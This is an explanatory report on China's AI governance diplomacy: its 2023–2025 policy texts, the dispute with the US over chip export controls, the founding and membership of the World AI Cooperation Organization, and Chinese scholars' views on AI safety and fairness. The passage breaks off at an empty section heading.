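# China's Position on Open International AI Cooperation

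## The Chinese government's case for open AI cooperation

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has argued that countries should develop artificial intelligence together, share the technology widely and write its rules through the United Nations. It has made this case in documents and speeches, most of them presented at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held yearly in Shanghai. Its main audience is the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, known as the Global South, and China counts itself among them. The case is also a response to the United States, which has tried since 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China.

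### Chips, fences and open weights

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, and American companies design most of the best ones. On 7 October 2022, the US government used that position to restrict China's access to the technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced new limits on the sale to China of high-end computing chips, goods for supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. These rules reached further than earlier export controls, which are government rules that ban or license the transfer of goods or technology abroad. They covered some goods from outside the United States, and officials would start from a "presumption of denial" for equipment bound for Chinese-owned factories producing advanced logic chips of 16 nanometres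 or smaller. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that month that US citizens and green card holders would also need a special licence to support advanced chip development in China.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the controls in October 2022 as part of a "small yard, high fence" approach. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks had credited the phrase to the former defence secretary Robert Gates in *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, which Majalla carried in late 2018. They took it to mean choosing few technologies to protect and protecting those aggressively, and they used it to argue against separating the two countries' technology sectors. Sullivan applied it to a more aggressive policy. Earlier policy had aimed to keep chips from military users and to preserve some advantage over competitors, but in September 2022 Sullivan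 said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described this as a major change of strategy. Controls on military technology can stay narrow, but the goal of keeping the largest possible lead sets no obvious limit on what to restrict.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its parameters, or "weights", the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and customers reach it through an interface that the owner can shut off. Chinese officials usually say "open source", a wider term that in software implies public code too. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation's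 *China Brief*, explains that open-weight models are appealing because local developers can adapt them and deploy them at home without relying on a foreign company's interface. Those developers still need chips to run the models.

### Three texts, none of them binding

Xi Jinping announced the first general statement of China's position, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) introduces its proposals with the words "we would like to suggest the following". China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General five days after the announcement, and the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) put it on record without a vote by member states.

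Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, released the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) at WAIC in July 2024, according to TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024). The declaration repeatedly uses the words "we agree", but it has no list of signatories and ends by looking forward to "positive responses" from governments and industry. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) followed on 26 July 2025. Its 13 points are the most detailed of the three documents, but their verbs are mostly "promote" and "explore", and the plan has no deadlines of its own, no budget and no penalties. None of the three documents places an obligation on governments.

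The Initiative, the earliest of these texts, called for AI technologies to reach the public "under open-source terms", with no qualification. The Declaration does not use the words "open source". It refers instead to a "spirit of openness and shared benefit", technology transfer and a fair distribution of AI infrastructure. The Action Plan returns to open source in more detail, covering cross-border developer communities, shared technical documentation, compatibility between products, and safety guidelines for the communities. But it calls for the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources", and does not define "sensitive". This qualification concedes much to the American position, since American officials also describe the technology they restrict as sensitive. By July 2026, China had added further conditions. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*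 (2026), published by Jiemian, supports open-source development "in a responsible manner", with sound protection of intellectual property and respect for companies' own choices. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference, media reports around that time suggested that some restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models might follow.

In the Initiative, issued a year after the chip controls, China made two complaints clearly aimed at Washington. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and it opposed disrupting the global supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". Neither complaint recurs in the Declaration or the Action Plan, perhaps because the drafters wanted documents that more governments could welcome. The closest passages are the Declaration's promise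 to "avoid technical barriers" and oppose "discriminatory and exclusive data training", and the Action Plan's call to reduce and remove technology barriers. Premier Li Qiang raised similar concerns in his speech opening WAIC 2024, asking for free trade in equipment, secure supply chains and a non-discriminatory environment, according to Akin Gump's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024), a law firm's summary. The 2026 Chair's Statement mentions supply chains again, next to a proposal to consider international trade rules for AI.

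China's proposals for the United Nations became more specific but less ambitious between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 China supported UN discussions on founding "an international institution to govern AI". In 2024 the Declaration called the UN the "main channel" for governance and asked for a stronger voice for developing countries. The 2025 Action Plan left out the governing institution and backed two UN mechanisms for advice and discussion, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On the same day, China proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in July 2026. Still, the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) noted that the Action Plan stressed the UN, while the AI plan the White House had published earlier that week stressed US leadership in setting global standards. More than 140 countries, including the United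 States, also co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI capacity-building that China had promoted, as New Atlas reported from WAIC 2024.

All three texts address safety, but in different terms. The Initiative is the plainest, saying that AI should always remain "under human control", that developers should test it by level of risk, and that major powers should be prudent with military uses. Neither later text repeats the military clause. The Declaration calls for "human decision-making and supervision" and adds the effect of AI on jobs and the prevention of hacking. On control, the Action Plan keeps only "controllability", but it proposes more practical measures, including shared information on threats, emergency response, more research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) and platforms on which countries could recognise one another's safety assessments. None of the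 documents names a capability that developers should refuse to build, or a test result that should stop a release.

The firmer language returned in July 2026, when Xi (2026) used his WAIC keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, to ask for AI to stay "always under human control" and for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubted that it shows concern about misaligned AI as Western safety researchers understand it.

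### The argument against the fence

On 8 October 2022, within a day of the US chip controls, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of weaponising technology and trade and said that this would not stop China's development, as Jeong reported in *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*. On 27 February 2024 Mao said that "small yard and high fence", the slogan for the controls, would neither hold back Chinese innovation nor help American companies, China Daily (2024) reported. These predictions, even if correct, show only that the controls are unwise. The argument that the controls are *wrong* is separate, and readers have to assemble it from the texts and speeches.

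The Chinese government's case starts with equality between countries. The Initiative says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". "Social system" matters most in this list because it gives a one-party state the same claim as a democracy. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, applied the same principle to international affairs generally at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. In *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism*, Ding (2025) asked for "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" and warned that the gap in AI between rich and poor countries was widening.

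The Action Plan opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". (Geopolitechs translated the phrase as "a potential international public good", which makes it an aim rather than a description.) Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily shut others out. Published model weights fit this definition well, since one user's copy takes nothing from another's. Chips, which the United States restricts, do not fit it at all, because a processor in use in one data centre is unavailable to every other. An action plan of 17 July 2026 from China's economic planning agency and other departments does list access to computing power among its eight areas, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). But the firmest promises in Xi's speech that day were 5,000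 training places for developing countries over five years, regional centres for AI applications, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

If AI is a common good to which all have equal rights, then controls on it amount to monopoly. Premier Li Qiang said at WAIC on 26 July 2025 that under "technological monopolies, controls and blockage", AI would become "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises", according to the Taipei Times. He also named the short supply of chips and computing power as a bottleneck. Ding Xuexiang had made a similar point earlier at Davos, where he answered a question by speaking of keeping innovation from becoming "a game reserved for rich countries and rich people", according to the official account, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). A week before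 Ding spoke, the foreign ministry had used nearly the same image to criticise new US export rules for AI, as reported in Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025).

The last step in the argument is that AI's risks cross borders, so rules that leave out some countries will fail everyone. At Davos, Ding compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver dares to accelerate only if the brakes work. He warned that "disorderly competition" between countries would become a "gray rhino", a highly probable but neglected threat. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) treated the phrase as significant because it had not come up before in connection with international AI competition, and because government action had tended to accompany it when officials used it about financial risks. As a remedy, Ding proposed a central role for the UN, modeled on its work in nuclear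 safety and biosecurity.

This step in the argument is much more persuasive about safety than about chips. Rivals can share test results and warn each other of accidents while refusing to sell each other chips. And if the danger is a disorderly race, free trade in chips might well make the race worse.

### The American reply

The US government defends its export controls on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in 2022 that China uses the restricted chips and computers to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, to run autonomous military systems and to commit human rights abuses. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, cites China's "military-civil fusion" strategy of drawing on commercial technology for the armed forces. If civilian purchases can end up serving the armed forces, a licence for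 civilian use offers little assurance.

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), Sullivan rejected China's charge that the measures were a "technology blockade". He said they covered "a narrow slice of technology" and a few countries "intent on challenging us militarily", and did not target emerging economies. Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) reported that he was still defending the small yard in October 2024, and that he said it made no sense to let companies sell technology that a country could use to gain a military advantage over the United States. On this view, China may develop whatever AI it likes but has no claim on American goods to do so.

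Chinese officials accuse Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far, though they do not deny that a state may protect its security. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made this accusation on 14 January 2025. Xi made the point more generally in July 2026, opposing both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The dispute is therefore about how broad the restrictions should be, and the record gives Beijing some support. Geoffrey Gertz, in CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), described a "significant expansion" of the restrictions under Biden and judged that the strategy's two goals, shifting the technology contest and leaving the world economy undisturbed, were inherently in conflict. The expansion continued after Biden. On 4 June 2026 China's commerce ministry protested against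 a US move to close chip "loopholes", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

The evidence hardest to reconcile with Sullivan's account comes from third countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew some chip controls after governments complained that the rules shut them out of technology they needed for AI, according to the news report *China slams US 'bullying' over new chip warnings*. At about the same time, it warned companies that using advanced AI chips from China's Huawei could breach US controls. China Daily reported that the Chinese commerce ministry told Washington to respect "other nations' rights to technological development", and this time the phrase described what had happened to countries other than China.

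The security case for restricting China's own access to chips is much stronger, and the three Chinese texts contain no answer to it. None mentions military-civil fusion, and the only clause on military AI, from 2023, calls for prudence.

### Sovereignty and individual rights

China ties equality among states to respect for sovereignty. The Initiative asks those who supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". The Chinese text, which Wang quotes, adds that suppliers should accept those countries' legal jurisdiction, a demand missing from the official English. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another state's internal affairs and "social systems". The Declaration adds respect for religious and cultural traditions and values, and says each country may regulate AI according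 to its "national conditions". The Action Plan adds respect for "developmental differences".

Such clauses protect a small country that buys its AI from a large foreign company, because they let the country's courts and regulators bind a supplier that might otherwise answer only to its home government. They also let whichever government is in power decide what counts as manipulation or disinformation, and the texts don't define either term in a way that might restrain it.

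Wang is concerned about that second effect. Wang argues that the Chinese framework puts sovereignty, state control and relations between governments first, gives little attention to actors outside government, and contains no commitment to freedom of expression or access to information, so its wide adoption would weaken the rights that AI affects most. Wang also links the framework to Chinese AI products, since Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and the resulting controls can remain after a model is exported and adapted. In one case Wang cites from the China Media Project, a chatbot for Uganda built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba repeated Beijing's preferred views of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. When the Council of Europe opened a treaty in September 2024 to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and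 the rule of law, China did not sign.

The texts support Wang's central point. They include privacy, non-discrimination and the interests of women and children, but not freedom of expression or access to information. Wang's complaint about actors outside government is somewhat overstated, since China invites companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals to take part in governance, and a section of the Declaration promises public consultation. The texts do not specify what these participants could do if they disagreed with their government.

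China argues that there is more than one legitimate way to govern AI. In 2023 it called for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", and the 2026 Chair's Statement extends that respect to histories, cultures and social systems. China's internet regulator also included a section on "respecting diverse governance models" in an initiative on AI agents that it released around the time of the same conference. Johanna Costigan, who points this out in DigiChina's *Forum*, thinks the offer of protection against exclusion will appeal to countries without a leading AI laboratory, which is most of the world. She doubts that Beijing would put diversity above its own political preferences, and gives Taiwan as an example. Developers there are building a language model on local government data and minority languages to reduce their dependence on Chinese models, and she finds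 it hard to imagine Beijing supporting them.

Diversity in this sense means diversity among states. Appealing to it is a reasonable reply to a foreign government that wants to export its own rules. But Wang objects on behalf of people inside a state, who may need protection from the same authority that the principle of diversity shields. The Chinese texts offer very little to people in that position.

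## The World AI Cooperation Organization and who has joined it

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at WAIC on 26 July 2025, and a signing ceremony followed less than a year later. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) described the proposal as part of China's support for "open, inclusive and equitable" AI development. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, said that the body would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China had not yet released details of the charter.

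Xi put the proposal to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in South Korea on 1 November 2025. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, he wanted the organisation to promote cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, but its timeline, leadership and structure were still unclear. On 17 June 2026, a month before the ceremony, officials told a press conference that they were stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

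Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for management and innovation in public services, represented her country, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July.

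The organisation is still being set up. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first member to do so, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members, without naming the latest one, and that China would work to get the organisation operating as an actual institution. Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) quotes no announcement of a head, a budget or a first meeting. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (经济日报, 2026), a commentary in China's state-run Economic Daily, praised the speed of ratification as proof of commitment. China did ratify quickly, but no other member had ratified by then.

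### What the agreement sets up

SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, gives the most detailed description of the agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may become a full member, and the Council may admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. The Council may also create working groups and subsidiary bodies. The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, and to respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity".

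SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is capacity building through training, joint research and policy exchanges meant to bring AI technology and services to developing countries. The second is to match governments and industries that need AI systems with suppliers, and to encourage countries to build open-source tools together. The third is to help the UN carry out its development goals and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on member states' common aims for digital technology. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, puts more weight on standards, listing the harmonisation of technical standards and making different countries' systems work together among WAICO's main functions.

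Reducing risk is one of the organisation's aims but not one of its three priorities. Neither SESEC nor the foreign ministry mentions any power to inspect a developer, limit a dangerous capability or settle a dispute between members. As they describe it, WAICO is mainly a development agency with a role in standards, which is very different from the "international institution to govern AI" that China supported in 2023.

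Neither account explains how the Council votes, who pays for the Secretariat, how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force or what a state must do to join later. These rules matter more than the statement of aims. If the Council works by consensus, even a small member such as Lesotho can block a Chinese proposal. If it works by majority, China needs enough other members to vote with it. If most of the money comes from voluntary contributions, the largest donor can shape the programme without winning a vote.

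### Who joined and who stayed away

SESEC lists the 37 named members by region. The dates of the later signatures come from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16, with Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
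| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese exchange centre's estimate that these countries hold nearly half of the world's people and territory. The estimate looks high for population, since the countries have roughly 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, including 1.4 billion in China.

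The list includes no member of the European Union or of the G7 group of rich democracies, so the United States, Britain and Japan are all missing, as are South Korea and Singapore. Some countries that China usually counts as partners are also absent, which is more awkward for it. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list, though they belong with China to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies. Thailand is not on it either, though its prime minister spoke at the WAIC opening and joined in the congratulations. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many governments came to Shanghai without signing.

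### What Xi offered

Xi's keynote on 17 July, his first in person at WAIC, set out four "observations" on governing AI, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He called for openness, including open source, so that every industry could benefit. He asked for stronger awareness of risk, with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He wanted AI to draw on humanity's common values and help civilisations learn from one another. He urged countries to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards to reach a global framework by consensus "at an early date".

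Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in his observation on risk, so his call for keeping AI under control came with a complaint about American policy. A government that accepts the call may not want to endorse the complaint. The same passage distinguishes "inherent" from "secondary" risks, roughly those that arise in the technology itself and those that follow from it. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Xiaomeng Lu of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group saw the prominence of this passage as a modest shift, because Chinese leaders had tended to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only briefly. She connected the change to the progress of Chinese models. A country near the frontier needs to show foreign governments that it shares their concerns.

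Xi's offers of training, application centres and weather warnings were more specific than anything in the published descriptions of WAICO. The 5,000 training places average 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 countries in the Group of 77, the developing countries' caucus at the UN. China will develop the application centres with six groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.

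China made all these offers in its own name, and countries can accept them without joining WAICO. For example, India could use a BRICS centre, and Thailand could use a Southeast Asian one. This supports China's claim that it is not reserving the benefits for a select group. It also leaves WAICO with less to do, since China has already promised much of the practical help through other channels.

### Beside the United Nations

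When China supported a new AI institution in 2023, it wanted countries to discuss the idea within the UN framework. WAICO's members instead founded it as an independent organisation under their own treaty. Ma Zhaoxu said at the UN in September 2025 that the new body could complement the UN's two mechanisms, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which lent the project some legitimacy. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that at WAIC the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, but it quotes only those two words of the remark, so it is hard to tell how warmly he meant it. His welcome also does not commit any UN member state. In the same speech, Guterres said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries"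 and that every nation needed a seat at the table. By that standard, the UN has a much stronger claim to govern AI than a body of 38 countries.

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and a panel of 40 experts on 26 August 2025. 潘 (2025), in *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*, reported that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called it essential that developing countries take a full part in shaping AI governance. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the ceremony in Shanghai. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society.

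A government might want more than the Dialogue offers, partly because the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and its current mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel declined to recommend policies because its chairs thought that recommendations would politicise the evidence. Neither body is equipped to train officials or find a supplier for a hospital system. In the consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, most of the other groups put safety first. Only governments put capacity building first, and WAICO's programme is close to what they asked for.

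Ma's word "complement" is fair for training and technology transfer but harder to defend for standards. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already works on AI testing and benchmarks. If WAICO's members agree on different ones, companies and regulators may have to choose between two systems. Xi's wording on the UN had also softened, from the "main channel" for governing AI in the 2024 Shanghai Declaration to recognising its "important role" in the official summary of the keynote.

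The United States objects to global AI governance at the UN as much as in Shanghai. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that his government would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United States still went to Geneva, though only at working level. Its representative, Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

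Kratsios's argument does not fit WAICO very well, since nobody has described the organisation as having central control. The United States has other reasons to stay out of an organisation that its main rival proposed and hosts. Still, its refusal helps China by letting Chinese officials present their country as the major power that wants common rules, and China gives up little by doing so while those rules remain unwritten.

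### Open to all, or a Chinese bloc?

Chinese officials base their case on the fact that any state may join, and Guo Jiakun repeated in November that China hoped more would. They also point to a gap left by other bodies. The Economic Daily commentary argues that governance is fragmented and that developing countries are badly under-represented in it. Li Yan directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a national security think tank. In an interview summarised by AI Safety in China, she accuses Washington of practising technology diplomacy with a small bloc of allies while shutting others out, and describes China's response as openness combined with self-reliance.

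Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China disagrees about WAICO's purpose. In DigiChina's *Forum*, she calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI and "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto ...". The stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Schaefer thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at technology governance, because many developing countries cannot afford the best American models and resent following rules that others wrote. But she would want a broader range of countries to sign before she believed the effort was gaining traction.

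Chinese officials deny that WAICO excludes anyone, and the record so far supports them, but Schaefer's worry is dependence, which can develop without exclusion. If WAICO's members agree on common formats, test methods and ways for AI agents to communicate, systems already built that way will become the easiest to buy, and switching suppliers later will mean replacing whatever was built around them. Nearly all the leading AI companies among the members are Chinese, and SESEC notes that most of the other members have limited technical capabilities. A platform that matches demand with supply would therefore, at least at first, mostly match foreign demand with Chinese supply. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

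Joint open-source work could weaken that dependence if members learn to change and run the systems themselves. The UN panel's first report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, attributes the AI divide to unequal capacity to influence how the technology develops, as well as unequal access to it. WAICO's promises on access are fairly clear, and its voting rules will show how much influence it offers.

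Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, thinks Beijing is recruiting friends "not from the west, but from the far larger rest" and making little effort to hide it. She also thinks China's claim to belong to the developing world becomes less plausible as its economic power grows. Lea Thome takes a similar view of the launch in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. She sees it as a sign of China's growing confidence in offering a non-Western order, and notes that the American executives and former officials who used to appear at WAIC were absent in 2026. She adds that little is known about WAICO so far and that any growth in its membership will be a useful measure of China's influence.

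Some specialists doubt that WAICO is much to worry about. Participants in a closed discussion reported by Brookings called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, with few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones. They were wrong about Africa, since ten of the original 29 signatories were African, but their point about commitments is much stronger. They also thought that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

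The membership has grown by almost a third since Schaefer wrote, but this growth does not obviously meet her condition. Iran and Sudan add little political range. Vietnam and Brunei are more interesting because both have competing claims with China in the South China Sea and neither simply follows Beijing. In late June, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev came to Shanghai to praise China's leadership. Participants in the Brookings discussion feared that the two initiatives together would deepen a split between an American and a Chinese camp, though Kazakhstan has for now joined both.

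## What Chinese scholars and safety institutions argue

Most Chinese scientists and policy scholars who write about AI governance want international cooperation, as their government does, but their reasons differ. Some fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that would spread across borders. Others think it unjust that developing countries have so small a part in the technology. Preventing a catastrophe requires the cooperation of the countries that build the most powerful models, above all the United States, but China can help developing countries without US approval, for example by training officials from Laos.

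### The argument from shared danger

Andrew Yao, dean of the College of AI at Tsinghua University, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. At WAIC in July 2024 he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans, and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, quotes the speech and profiles several colleagues who share the worry. One is Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who in May 2023 signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and has also briefed the UN Security Council on the subject. In March 2026 he chaired a discussion among more than 50 experts on a planned report about the risks of frontier AI (the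 most advanced models), according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

Like Yao, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, co-authored a May 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". That July, several Chinese institutions published a paper, drafted mainly by Xue, that described AI *safety* as a global public good. The term fits safety better than it fits AI as a whole, which is how the Action Plan uses it. If one laboratory finds a way to keep a dangerous system under control, every country is safer, including those that paid nothing for the research. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, which is a good argument for dividing it by agreement.

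Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a more technical agenda. On 31 March 2026 he opened the work of an expert group whose vice-chairs come from bodies such as the national internet emergency centre and a police ministry research institute. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* quotes his call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". He also wanted countries to explore recognising one another's test results, so that regulators abroad could rely on an evaluation done in Shanghai.

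Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has more doubts about whether any of this is feasible. In the *South China Morning Post* on 12 February 2025, she wrote that "few can see much promise" while geopolitical tensions "cast a shadow over scientific collaboration". She concluded that the major AI powers should work on catastrophic risks separately from the rest of their rivalry.

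In the same article, Fu defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio has warned that publishing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu granted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. She has a point about hidden faults, which outsiders can look for only if they have the model. But transparency does not help much against a terrorist who downloads the weights and strips out the safeguards, because the developer cannot recall the weights.

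Not everyone in China agrees with these prominent scholars. Many people there see warnings of doom as remote and distinctly Western, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that humans could lose control of very advanced AI, but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks it is unlikely to happen soon. When Dario Amodei of the American company Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). Chinese officials may agree with Yao about the danger even though they reject a slowdown, the most obvious way to reduce it.

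### The argument from fairness

*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), which Yao Xu of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote with a team for WAIC 2026, describes an "intelligence divide" in computing power, data, languages and skills. The team argues that without help, developing countries may continue to supply data, buy other people's products and follow other people's rules. Yao Xu is also secretary-general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists the centre among the initiatives launched there, so it is close to official policy.

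The team's remedy is "capacity co-building", in which rich and poor countries would together build local computing centres, models for languages with little training data, and tools for each country to test AI itself. The team says cooperation should not stop at buying equipment, gaining access to a platform or "short-term training". This proposal goes beyond the training places Xi offered in July 2026.

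The Fudan report is also franker about China's interests than the official texts are. It says both China and the United States try to spread their domestic testing and compliance rules abroad to draw third countries into "their respective ecosystems". Once a country has joined one, that ecosystem's standards and data flows make it hard to leave. Kendra Schaefer has much the same worry about WAICO. Yet the report presents Malaysia as a model of "sovereign" AI while describing a Malaysian system that runs on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models.

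Yao Xu's team observes that Western governments have played down AI safety since 2025, and suggests that technical safety work could become a "potential common denominator across jurisdictions" because it is less politically sensitive. The team treats safety as a convenient place to start cooperating, while Andrew Yao sees it as the reason to cooperate.

The two camps overlap in practice. Xiao Qian, Fu Ying's deputy at CISS, hosted Yao Xu on a podcast on 24 July 2026. The programme notes in CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) praise WAICO for "strengthening the representation and voice of Global South countries", but they also include a discussion of how Americans see it, as "a geopolitical instrument or a multilateral public good". According to Tsinghua University, Xue Lan has presented a draft World AI Capacity Index at a forum where speakers stressed support for developing countries.

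### The Party journal on losing control

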